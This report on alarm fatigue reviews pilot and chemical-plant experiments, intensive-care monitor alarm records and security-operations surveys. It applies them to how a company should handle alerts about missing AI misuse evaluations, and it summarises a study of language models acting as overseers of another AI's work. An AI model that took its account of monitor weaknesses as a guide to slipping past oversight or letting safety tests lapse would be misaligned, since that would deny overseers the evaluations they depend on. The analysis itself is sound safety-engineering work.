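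Other experiments contradict these findings. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms weakened reliance, although they had not designed their experiments to look for this effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots tracked a target better when the alarm was adjusted in a way that made false alerts more likely. But the adjustment also made the alarm miss fewer dangers, which gave the pilots a good reason to trust its silence.

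For the company, this means that needless gap pages could also lead staff to lose confidence in the alerts and double-check systems that are working. Some doubt that no alert means no problem would be useful where nobody has built a gap alert, but it takes attention away from other work.

### When people can check an alarm

Participants in the early experiments often had to guess whether an alarm was true. The operations team can check an alarm by rerunning the misuse test. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 participants in all, to find out how much difference checking makes.

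Participants played operators in a chemical plant. They ordered supplies by solving sums while containers passed through an automatic quality check. A red light meant that a container was probably faulty, and a green light meant that it was probably fine. The experimenters varied how many containers were faulty in each group, so that the share of correct red lights ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for any wrong one.

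In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether a red light was correct. When 10% of the red lights were correct, students eventually responded to only about 16% of them. Across the three groups in which no more than half of the red lights were correct, 16 of 35 students ignored over 90% of them. This was sensible because ignoring an alarm that is probably false earns more points on average and leaves more time for sums.

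In the second experiment, 80 students could look up a container's true state, but each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do sums. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine red lights in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Students whose red lights were 70% correct made the right decision only 82% of the time, because they more often acted without checking. Checking left less time for the other task, and students in the groups with the less reliable alarms placed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

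Making the check slower had little effect. In the third experiment, where it took about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, which added that task and returned to the shorter check, students ignored most red lights when 10% were correct. When 30% were correct, checking was still the most common response.

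In the first experiment, all 35 students in the groups with the most reliable green lights let at least 90% of green-lit containers through, even though about one in seven was faulty in one of those groups. Students who could check the containers were more careful. They checked almost none of the green-lit containers when 2% were faulty and about 40% when 7% were. Students who faced the same 7% fault rate but had a third task to do checked only about 9%. People seem to rely more on the absence of an alarm when they have too much to do.

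The two people on duty on 2 July, with forty other alerts in front of them, most resemble the students in the fourth experiment. They may well ignore a gap alert that rarely leads to anything, even if it has a button that reruns the test. These results are another reason to prefer an automatic rerun, which needs none of their attention.

Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding orders to respond to every alarm when they cannot check the alarms and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots already have such orders for collision warnings. For a gap that software cannot close, the equivalent would be a written rule stating who investigates it and by when.

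### Alarms with more than two levels

Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, note that most warning systems turn a continuous signal about the likelihood of danger into a yes or a no. A likelihood alarm has three or more levels, so it keeps more of that information. A gap alert would be similar if it started as a ticket and then paged someone as the result aged.

The evidence that extra alarm levels help is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe describe two earlier studies with encouraging results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that a likelihood alarm improved people's handling of the alarms when their other task was difficult, but did not improve their performance on that task. St. John and Manes (2002) found that likelihood information made people more accurate in a visual search, though the search was their only task.

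Wickens and Colcombe then ran two experiments of their own, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft, and clicked on any that would come within three miles. The two-level alarm was either silent or signalled a conflict. The three-level alarm added a warning for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. The researchers expected pilots to leave the tracking task quickly only for serious alerts.

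The experiments showed no general benefit from the three-level alarm. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with it, and pilots were no better at identifying conflicts. They responded faster with it when tracking was easy but slower when tracking was hard. In the second experiment, it made them less accurate when tracking was hard. The alarm may not have helped because its middle level left the decision to the pilot. In the first experiment, 10 of the 21 middle-level alerts were real conflicts, so these alerts gave pilots little indication of whether a conflict was real.

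Likelihood alarms seem most useful to people who have no other information, and Manzey and colleagues mention a later experiment that found a clear improvement in that situation. The pilots could check for themselves by looking at the aircraft, much as the operations team can check by rerunning a test. A graded gap alert may still work better than the pilots' alarm did if each level comes with an instruction. A busy person can act on "rerun this today" or "call the safety lead now" more easily than on "possibly dangerous". None of these experiments tested levels with instructions.

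### Whether people read enough into silence

In Grossman's and Milgrom's theory, people assume the worst about anything withheld from them. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. A sender has private information and chooses whether to disclose it, and a receiver then decides how to act.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was missing, at least without repeated feedback about what had been withheld. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Contrary to the theory, senders seem to have withheld bad news because they expected receivers not to be suspicious enough.

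The operations team is in a harder position than the receivers, who knew that another player had the information. The team may be looking at an ordinary crash. It may also never learn what a withheld result was, so it gets little feedback that could make it more suspicious. If it assumed that every gap was a crash, it would only file tickets for gaps like those in the earlier example of hidden results, which justified a page.

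A company could include the state of the test run in the alert, so that follow-up doesn't depend on someone becoming suspicious. If the log shows that the test finished but no count arrived, an ordinary crash is no longer a good explanation. Either the result was lost in transit or somebody has it, and in both cases a person should ask about it.

### AI models as overseers

A company with too many alerts might let an AI model sort them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to study how five language models check another AI's work. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were supposed to meet every criterion in a request, such as a low price and good food. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and a displayed customer review always revealed the problem.

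The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps that the recommending AI had supposedly taken. Recommendations came with no trace, a short summary, or a detailed account that listed each criterion as checked. The detailed account made the overseers more suspicious. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, a detailed trace reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero compared with no trace, and raised false alarms (rejections of correct work) from 39% to 60%. The overseers' ability to tell good work from bad hardly changed (d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7). Mostly, they needed less evidence to reject a recommendation.

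Each percentage comes from about 285 judgments, so the detailed trace prevented only about four missed errors and caused about sixty false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a miss is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. Their figure assumes that half of the work is faulty. If the chance of a fault were 4.8%, as in the example of the updated assistant, a miss would have to be about 300 times as bad.

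Naming the restaurant in each review reduced false alarms considerably. With the most elaborate trace, the worst model's rate fell from 96% to 65%. About half of the remaining wrongful rejections across all models happened because no review confirmed some criterion, and the overseers treated "not proven" as "wrong". An AI with the same habit would be a poor judge of gap alerts, since it would tend to treat a missing test as a failed one.

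The effect also varied widely between models. Without restaurant names, the most elaborate trace raised false alarms by only 8 to 11 percentage points in the two models from Anthropic, but from 58% to 96% in the most suspicious model. That model was almost equally confident when it was right and when it was wrong, so a company could not have used its confidence to filter out the mistakes. Results from five models cannot establish what makes an overseer steady, and the 19 restaurant tasks differ greatly from a queue of safety alerts. But a company that hands the queue to an AI would still have to choose between misses and false alarms, and would need to measure both on cases where it already knows the answer.

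### Forty failures in forty minutes

Most of the alarm experiments had to fit many dangers into a short session. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment faced 40 gauge failures in 40 minutes. In the chemical plant, even the group with the fewest faulty containers saw five in about 13 minutes. Wickens and Colcombe concede that their pilots met more conflicts than they would in real airspace. A monthly misuse test, by contrast, produces twelve results a year. If one gap appeared every month and each had a 4.8% chance of concealing a danger, the team would wait almost two years, on average, for the first gap that concealed one.

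The chemical plant students had 100 practice trials with feedback, and then the experimenters told them exactly how reliable the alarm was. The operations team would learn much more slowly that its gap alerts are usually harmless, so the cry-wolf effect might take longer to appear. But the team would rarely have seen a gap alert that proved worth answering, which might make the effect harder to reverse.

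The volunteers also stood to lose only a few points or euros, and in the chemical plant task the penalty for a miss was no larger than for a false alarm. Answering an alarm in that task took a click or two, while finding out why a test has crashed can take hours. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the easy response made people more willing to act on reliable alarms than they would be at work.

Each of these experiments used a single alarm system, which is their most important limitation for the company. They show that people respond less to an alarm that is often wrong, but not whether frequent harmless gap alerts make people slower to answer a separate, more reliable hazard alert, which is the effect behind the assumed fall from 95% to 90%. Hospital wards come closer to that situation, because nurses there answer several kinds of alarm from the same monitors for years.

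## Alarm records from hospital wards

Intensive care monitors store their alarms, including hundreds of thousands about weak or missing signals. These records show how hospitals rank such signal problems against dangers to patients.

### How a heart monitor raises its alarms

Electrodes on the patient's skin pick up the heart's electrical signals, which the monitor combines into several "leads" that each show the heartbeat from a different angle. Pelter and Drew (2015), in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue*, sort the monitor's alarms into three types. An arrhythmia alarm indicates a change in heart rhythm, such as asystole, in which the heart stops beating. A parameter alarm indicates that a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood oxygen, has crossed a limit. A technical alarm indicates a poor signal, for example from a loose electrode or a low battery.

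The first two types are hazard alerts. The technical alarm is the closest hospital counterpart of a gap alert, because an arrhythmia may go undetected while the signal is missing. The main difference is the length of the gap. A heart monitor takes readings continuously and may lose only a few seconds of data, while a company that misses a monthly misuse test can lose a month's worth.

A technical alarm can also explain a false hazard alarm. Pelter and Drew describe a patient whose monitor gave "low voltage" and "asystole" (no heartbeat) alarms all night. A nurse and a doctor checked him, found him well and correctly concluded that the monitor was misreading his heart. The "low voltage" alarm meant that the signal was too weak for the software to count every heartbeat, which explained the false asystole alarms. Switching to a lead with a stronger signal would have fixed the problem, but they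 silenced all the alarms instead, and he died before anyone checked him again.

### One month in five intensive care units

Pelter and Drew also summarise a study by Drew's team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which recorded every alarm from 461 patients in 77 intensive care beds over 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, of which 1,154,201 were for arrhythmias, 612,927 were for vital signs and 791,632 were technical. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

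Four nurse researchers then examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six audible types and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with a weak signal produced 5,725 of these alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The researchers did not judge the technical alarms in this way, so 88.8% is not an estimate of how often gap alerts are wrong. Only about 9% of the false arrhythmia alarms came with a poor signal, and many of the rest arose because the software misread a signal that the researchers could read easily. A hospital that fixed all its electrodes could therefore still have most of its false hazard alarms.

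Nearly 80% of the technical alarms were silent messages, but Drew's team did not consider them harmless. A nurse who sees "Lead I Fail" has to know that this lead depends on the electrodes for both arms, and few nurses do. The team suggested that monitors name the faulty electrode instead. A gap alert that reads "no misuse result for July" also does not identify the fault. An alert that reads "The test stopped after 212 requests because the model's request limit was reached" would show the operations team what to fix.

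### Silent text or a foghorn

*Technical Alarms During Continuous ECG Monitoring in the Intensive Care Unit* (Tungol, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the UCSF recordings for three kinds of technical alarm in 456 of the patients. An "artefact" alarm means the signal is noisy, often because the patient is moving. If noise fills more than 20 of the previous 30 seconds, the monitor suspends arrhythmia detection and raises a second kind of alarm. The third kind means the monitor has no readable heart signal.

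| Technical alarm | Arrhythmia detection that remains | How the monitor alerts staff | Number of alarms | Share lasting two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Lethal rhythms only, perhaps less accurately | Silent text | 557,018 | 58% |
| Suspended detection | None | Repeating foghorn tone | 3,378 | 61% |
| Lost signal | None | Repeating foghorn tone | 12,367 | 64% |

The monitors stayed silent while they could still detect the most dangerous rhythms, and sounded the foghorn once they could detect none. As a result, only about 3% of these 572,763 alarms made a sound. Monitors from another manufacturer, Philips, also give a silent alert when the heart signal is noisy, according to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*. These settings are evidence of what designers and hospitals thought sensible, but the alarm counts can't show whether patients would have done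 better under different settings. Tungol and colleagues note that there are no established guidelines for the best configuration.

The distinction between partial and total loss also applies to safety evaluations. Suppose July's misuse test had stopped after 495 of its 500 requests, and the model had fulfilled four. Even if it had fulfilled the remaining five, the total would have been nine, within the company's limit of ten. The company would know that the model had passed despite the incomplete test, so a ticket would be enough. If the test had stopped after 50 requests, the company could not rule out a failure. It is therefore sensible to raise the priority when the remaining evidence is no longer enough to rule out the danger, much as the monitor sounds its foghorn when it can no longer detect a lethal rhythm.

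### How long to wait before sounding an alarm

Of the 15,745 technical alarms that sounded the foghorn, 63% were for gaps of two seconds, so a three-second delay would have prevented them. Only 94 were for gaps of between five and fifteen minutes. Tungol and colleagues conclude that these alarms are too sensitive and suggest adding a delay, such as five minutes, but call for research into what length would be safe.

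Five minutes looks too long for a patient whose heart could fail at any moment. In the original study, Drew's team confirmed 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, but all 12 were life-threatening. The team concluded that even a 30-second wait before that alarm would be too extreme. A 30-second wait may be more acceptable for a signal fault, because most signal faults are unrelated to arrhythmias. But a monitor that can't detect arrhythmias for five minutes could miss an entire fatal episode.

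The first few seconds of delay therefore bring most of the benefit, and each further minute removes fewer alarms while leaving the patient unmonitored for longer. Other records contain many brief alarms too. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compared a wireless patch with a hospital's standard monitors, and 301 of the standard monitors' 405 technical alarms lasted less than 30 seconds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

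Delaying alarms works in hospitals because many signal faults clear up without help, for instance when the patient stops moving. A crashed misuse test has to be restarted, so a delay helps only if the test is rerun in the meantime. For the company, the equivalent of a three-second delay is to hold the alert for as long as one automatic rerun takes, which might be an hour.

The gaps may be more harmful than their length suggests. Tungol and colleagues left out every alarm longer than 20 minutes, reasonably assuming that those patients were away for a procedure or being washed. But this cutoff would also exclude any alarm that lasted that long because nobody had reattached an electrode. Brief gaps also add up. Among patients who lost their signal at least once, the total time without it averaged almost 20 minutes, although half lost less than ten.

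Gaps were also unevenly distributed. About half of the patients never had a suspended-detection alarm, while one had 256. Patients with a tremor had them at nearly four times the rate of other patients, and smokers at about twice the rate, perhaps because nicotine withdrawal made them restless. A company could look for similar clusters among its own tests. If the same test crashes every month, the company should repair it permanently and check whether the model's behaviour is causing the crashes.

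A monitoring system still needs to record gaps for which it sounds no alarm. In the comparison of the patch with standard monitors, the standard system did not store its "Cannot analyse ECG" alert in its alarm history. An investigator had to find those gaps by searching the recordings for stretches where the software had not labelled the rhythm. They made up 120 of the 405 technical alarms, so anyone relying on the stored history would have missed about 30% of the total.

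### Do harmless alarms slow nurses down?

Laboratory volunteers respond slowly to unreliable alarms, but for years there was little evidence that nurses do too. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect by filming 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the monitor, the patient, and every door and window a nurse could look through.

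The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Among alarms about the patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. The researchers measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room after each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was there. They compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

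Nurses responded more slowly after more non-actionable alarms. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the times were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes. Only the differences from the group with the fewest alarms were statistically significant.

The ward's raw figures suggest that the harm is in the slowest responses. The median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more non-actionable alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with at least 17.8 minutes after fewer than 30. A company that tracked only its team's typical response time could miss the same problem, so it should also track the slowest tenth of responses to hazard alerts.

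The study analysed only 647 responses, too few to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were. A patient who sets off many alarms may also have a nurse with more to do. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four said this made them respond faster. Some of the delay may also have been sensible, since a nurse who has just checked a patient several times has reason to expect that the next alarm is false too.

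These results are closer to the company's problem than the laboratory experiments are, because the non-actionable alarms included technical ones and the researchers measured responses to potentially critical alarms. But they grouped technical alarms with false alarms and with correct alarms that needed no response, so the effect of gap alerts alone is unknown. They also measured delay rather than the share of alarms that nurses never answered. The study therefore supports the assumption that responses to hazard alerts fall, but not the assumed size of the fall, from 95% to 90%.

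The hospital's phone messages may have made the delays worse. Most alarms about a patient's condition also sent the nurse a message with the room number and the word "monitor" but not the cause, so a nurse elsewhere on the ward could not tell whether the alarm was serious. If the company's gap alerts and hazard alerts looked equally alike, the team could learn from harmless gaps to respond slowly to both. Clear labels might limit that effect, although this study did not test them.

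*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, describes a second hospital study that found a smaller difference. On an adult surgical ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most oxygen alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference, which suggests that a high number of alarms can slow people down even when the alarms are correct. Frequent gap alerts could therefore slow responses too, even though they are nearly always correct.

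*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a later study by the Philadelphia group, found that the average response time was more than ten minutes and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, found that researchers still had no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, which is part of why the evidence on it remains hard to combine.

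### Which remedies reduce alarms safely

Paine and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published up to April 2015, in which between 74% and 99% of monitor alarms were not actionable. Eight studies tested ways to reduce alarms. The most promising were wider alarm limits, short alarm delays, and disposable wires or daily electrode changes, but the reviewers considered all of them unproven. Most of the eight studies changed several things at once, and only five checked whether patients came to harm.

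The remedies also differ in their risks to patients. In one randomised trial, lowering the blood-oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the usual limit. The same researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by a similar amount, but staff would have learned of sudden, severe drops later. In another randomised trial, disposable wires reduced alarms about lost signals by 29%, with no reported harm to patients, but had little effect on artefact alarms.

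Wider alarm limits and longer delays hide some real dangers along with the harmless alarms, while better wires prevent gaps in monitoring. A company that gets too many alerts about missing or outdated evaluations should therefore start by making its testing systems more reliable, which reduces the alerts without hiding any real gaps.

Prompting staff to adjust their own alarms has had modest results. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluated software that suggested new limits when someone had silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour or a patient had spent more than a fifth of that time in alarm. In a 56-bed unit, heart-rate, breathing-rate and blood-pressure alarms fell by 9% to 16%, while oxygen alarms barely changed. Fewer nurses reported having seen someone ignore an important alarm, but the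 study had no comparison unit and two of its authors worked for the software's manufacturer. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reported that programmes combining several measures were associated with safer monitoring and fewer alarms that required no action.

### The alarm that became more common

Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor alarm fatigue*, described a project to reduce alarms at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Staff on a 15-bed unit for patients who needed close monitoring changed the default settings, learned to adjust them for individual patients, and revised which alarms made a sound. The hospital also modified the monitors' software. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, reported that critical monitor alarms fell by 43% from about a year earlier. The hospital extended the work to other units.

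The unit had fewer alarms in total after the project, but its monitors suspended arrhythmia detection more often. Tungol and colleagues report that suspended-detection alarms rose 76%, from 634 to 1,116. Alarms about lost signals also increased, by 314.

Tungol and colleagues call the reason for the increase unclear but offer a possible explanation. The project changed some audible alarms to silent messages, and if the alarm for suspended detection was among them, nurses would have been less likely to notice the problem and fix it. The original account does not establish whether the project silenced that alarm. The increase could also have come from patients moving more or from a change in how the software counted alarms.

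The explanation is plausible enough for a company to guard against it. If the company moved all its gap alerts from pages to tickets, its team would have fewer interruptions, but failed tests could wait longer for repair and more models could run without a current result. A manager who looked only at the number of pages might call the change a success, so the company would also need to track how many required results were missing at any time, and for how long.

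In a different Johns Hopkins project, the same alarm became rarer when staff worked on its cause. After nurses began replacing electrodes every day, suspended-detection alarms fell by 60% on one unit and 74% on another, but alarms about lost signals rose by 39.

### Which detached electrode matters

The foghorn rule ranks an alarm by how much detection the monitor has lost, whoever the patient is. A panel that ECRI held in June 2024 added the patient's risk as a factor. TechNation, a magazine for medical-equipment staff, reports that ECRI engineer Priyanka Shah discussed telemetry, in which patients wear a portable heart monitor as they move around. She argued that when an electrode detaches from a patient with a heart condition, staff must respond immediately, because the patient's heart could fail while unmonitored. In some cases, the alarm may be an early sign of a lethal arrhythmia. She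 considered the same alarm much less urgent if the patient is in hospital for something unrelated to the heart.

When a ward monitors every patient, electrodes come loose both on patients who are at risk and on those who are not. The alarms look alike, so staff have to work out which ones matter. Shah proposes monitoring only the patients who are at risk and stopping when they no longer need it. This would matter a good deal on telemetry wards, where technical alarms are among the most common kinds, according to Flack (2017) of the AAMI Foundation, a medical technology safety organization.

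The urgency of a gap should therefore depend on the model as well as the test. A missing misuse test matters more for a public assistant that can write working malicious code than for a small internal model that sorts invoices. The company could also stop requiring tests that would not change any decision, which would eliminate alerts about gaps in them. But someone should make that choice in advance and write down the reason, because a tired team has an incentive to declare a test unnecessary when it fails.

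Hospitals can rank gaps by risk more easily than AI companies can, because doctors can identify a heart patient from symptoms, blood tests and earlier recordings before anyone attaches the monitor. For an AI model, the missing evaluation may be the main source of information about its danger. Without it, the company would have to judge the risk from other evidence, such as the last valid result, the model's general ability, its number of users and the size of the latest update. If a new model has no earlier result and its abilities are unknown, the company has no basis for treating it as low risk.

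## Alert records and surveys from security teams

In security teams, a few people use software to monitor thousands of machines, and every day they must choose which alerts to leave unread. They can also lack the information they need to judge a gap in the logs, because the missing entries may have been the only record of an attack.

### From log to analyst

Servers, firewalls and login systems keep logs, which record events such as sign-ins and downloads. A security operations centre (SOC) usually gathers them in a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store with detection rules that search the logs for signs of attack. One rule might raise an alert when an account fails to log in fifty times and then succeeds. Other alerts come from separate tools, such as software that monitors each laptop, and some rules combine several alerts. CardinalOps, which sells software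 for improving detection rules, found that the average SIEM handles 259 log types from nearly 24,000 sources, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025).

Analysts then triage the alerts, often starting with those that the tools label most severe. Ndichu and colleagues describe three tiers of staff. The first sorts the alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden attackers and examines evidence after an attack. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the security training company SANS, reports that the usual size for a SOC is ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs operate day and night. Ten people working 40-hour weeks can keep only about two on duty around the clock, the same number as at the invented company.

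### How many alerts go unread

In 2026, the Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners about their alerts. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, paid for the survey. The average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). That works out to about 230 investigations per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift, so either many were very brief or software did much of the investigating.

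Another vendor, Prophet Security, surveyed 250 security professionals and found that they left 28% of alerts uninvestigated, compared with 63% in the Ponemon survey, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Of Prophet's respondents, 60% said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. That percentage counts people who remembered at least one such case, so it doesn't measure the chance that any particular uninvestigated alert is dangerous.

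SANS has published a third estimate, but its source is unclear. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which summarises a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, attributes two figures to the 2025 SOC survey: two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, and nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. In the paper's abstract, Fuchs (2026) attributes only the first figure to the survey. Crowley's published report of the survey contains neither. The summary also includes a calculation that can be checked more easily: giving 4,500 daily alerts ten minutes each would take 750 hours, a full day's work for 94 analysts.

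The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), sponsored by the security company Rapid7, also asked security staff about false positives. Among respondents, 73% named them as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier, and one in five put their false-positive rate above 80%. But only 43% said their organisation tracked this rate, so many of the answers were probably impressions rather than measurements.

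Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC between 2018 and 2022. There were 11 known successful attacks in that period, or about one for every ten million alerts. The earlier figure of 0.01% of daily alerts linked to real attacks comes from the same SOC. In slides, Yang (2024) identifies it as a US supercomputing centre with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users, so a private company's ratio could be quite different. After an attack, staff there took 53 days on average to investigate and understand it.

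There is good evidence that security teams receive more alerts than they can handle, but the share that goes unread is uncertain. The companies that paid for the estimates of this share also sell ways to reduce it.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security operations center (SOC) staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of the team's alarms that were false positives. Survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One estimated finding a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another estimated finding 50 in every 200.

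Many of the alarms that analysts called false positives were correct. The interviewees distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", in which the rule detects what it was written to detect but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to tolerate it. For example, one set of rules flagged computers with vulnerable versions of Java, and many client companies had a lot of these computers. This distinction may help explain why SOC staff in an earlier study, discussed by Alahmadi and colleagues, did not consider false positives a significant problem.

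The Java alert is similar to a gap alert because it reports a weakness that an attacker could use, rather than an attack, and it keeps coming back until somebody updates the software or changes the rule. People could start to ignore the company's gap alerts in the same way unless someone runs each missing test or drops it from the list.

Analysts respected alarms from rules they had written for their own organisation, and distrusted tools that did not explain their alarms. In a survey of 307 practitioners, Anvilogic (2026) found that 66% of false positives came from rules supplied by vendors. A gap alert based on the company's own list of required tests should be easier to trust, provided it names the test and explains why it is required.

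Incentives also affect how many alarms people pass on. An engineer at a SOC that serves outside customers said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm, so they raised many to be safe. If the company blamed its operations team only for missed dangers, the team would have the same reason to page someone about every missing or outdated evaluation. The seven SOCs were mostly British and in the security industry, and the researchers recruited through senior contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what can happen in a SOC than of how often it happens.

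Mistrust of alarms also discourages automatic responses. When attackers broke into the US retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool flagged their malware. Staff in Bangalore alerted a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because most SOCs fear that a false positive will disrupt the business. In Lemon's survey, only 13% of organisations had fully integrated automatic responses. Someone would probably likewise disable a gate on the company's assistant if it often blocked a safe model because a test had crashed.

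### What happens to low-priority alerts

According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely too much on the severity scores that their tools assign. The researchers reviewed 87 core studies of AI systems for screening alerts, but only a small subset had tested a system in a working security operations center. There is therefore little independent evidence of how many real attacks an automatic ranking would leave at the bottom of a queue.

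Intezer, which sells AI software that investigates alerts, analysed more than 25 million alerts from its customers (Schonberg, 2026, *Alert fatigue is costing you*). Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that a tool had labelled low-severity or informational. Schonberg estimates that this amounts to about 50 real threats a year that nobody investigates at a typical organisation with 450,000 annual alerts.

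The figure can support either side of the argument about urgency. Severity labels look accurate by this measure, since about 99% of incidents began with a higher-priority alert. Finding the rest would also take a lot of work. If 400,000 of the 450,000 alerts were low-priority and each took ten minutes to review, the SOC would need about 1,300 hours for every threat it found.

However, 50 threats a year is about one a week, and a single intrusion can be very harmful. A SOC that never opens low-priority alerts also can't discover that it has labelled some of them wrongly. Intezer found these incidents because its software investigated every alert. One possible compromise is for software to make the first check on low-priority alerts, just as the company's software can rerun a missing test.

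Schonberg's numbers for laptops, servers and other endpoints are harder to interpret. He first writes that nearly 2% of endpoint incidents came from low-priority alerts. If so, real incidents are seldom labeled low-priority. He later gives a different quantity, writing that 1.9% of low-priority endpoint alerts were real incidents. That would be one alert in 53, close to the 2% chance of danger at which the invented company would page someone.

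Neglected queues also change the earlier comparison between a page and a ticket, which assumed that someone would deal with a ticket within a week. Suppose the team deals with only 37% of its tickets in that time, and the other gaps last until the next monthly test, about four weeks later. The average delay is then 2.9 weeks. If the harm grows in proportion to the delay, it rises from 50 units to about 145, and the threshold for a page falls from 2% to 0.7%, so a plain gap with a 1% chance of danger would justify a page. Before filing gaps as tickets, the company should check how many tickets its team closes, and how quickly.

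### Rules that can never fire

SOCs also have detection rules that raise no alerts because the rules are broken. A rule might search for a field called "source address" after a software update has renamed it. The rule stays switched on but never finds a match. The invented company's alert rule could fail in the same way if it looked for "misuse count" after the test program had started to record "misuse total".

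CardinalOps examined more than 13,000 detection rules from hundreds of working SIEMs in 2025 and found that 13% on average could never fire. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* lists misconfigured data sources and missing log fields among the causes.

CardinalOps' estimates of the share of broken rules have varied from year to year. BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk* (2021) reported 25%, and its *Enterprise SIEMs fall short on detecting attacks* (2022) reported 15%. Security Magazine reported 12% for 2023, and Alger (2024), in *Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK tactics are covered by SIEMs*, reported 18%. The 2024 sample had only 3,000 rules, so some of the variation may come from differences in the organisations CardinalOps examined.

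In earlier research by the same company, 15% of rules produced 95% of the tickets that SOCs handled, according to Security Magazine. A few noisy rules could therefore overwhelm a team while other rules failed unnoticed.

Picus Security, another vendor, looks for failures using harmless simulated attacks. Its customers run them on their live systems, and Picus checks whether each one leaves a log and raises an alert. In 2025, log collection problems accounted for half of detection rule failures, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. The systems logged 54% of the simulated behaviour and raised alerts for 14%.

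The 2026 results cover more than 338 million simulated attacks. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that the share of rule failures caused by log collection fell to 41%, while the share caused by performance problems rose from 24% to 49%. Log collection's share could have fallen simply because performance problems became more common. The share of attacks logged rose to 58%, which suggests a real but small improvement, but the share that raised an alert was still 14%. On average, about 42 of every 100 simulated attacks left no log, and roughly another 44 left a log but raised no alert.

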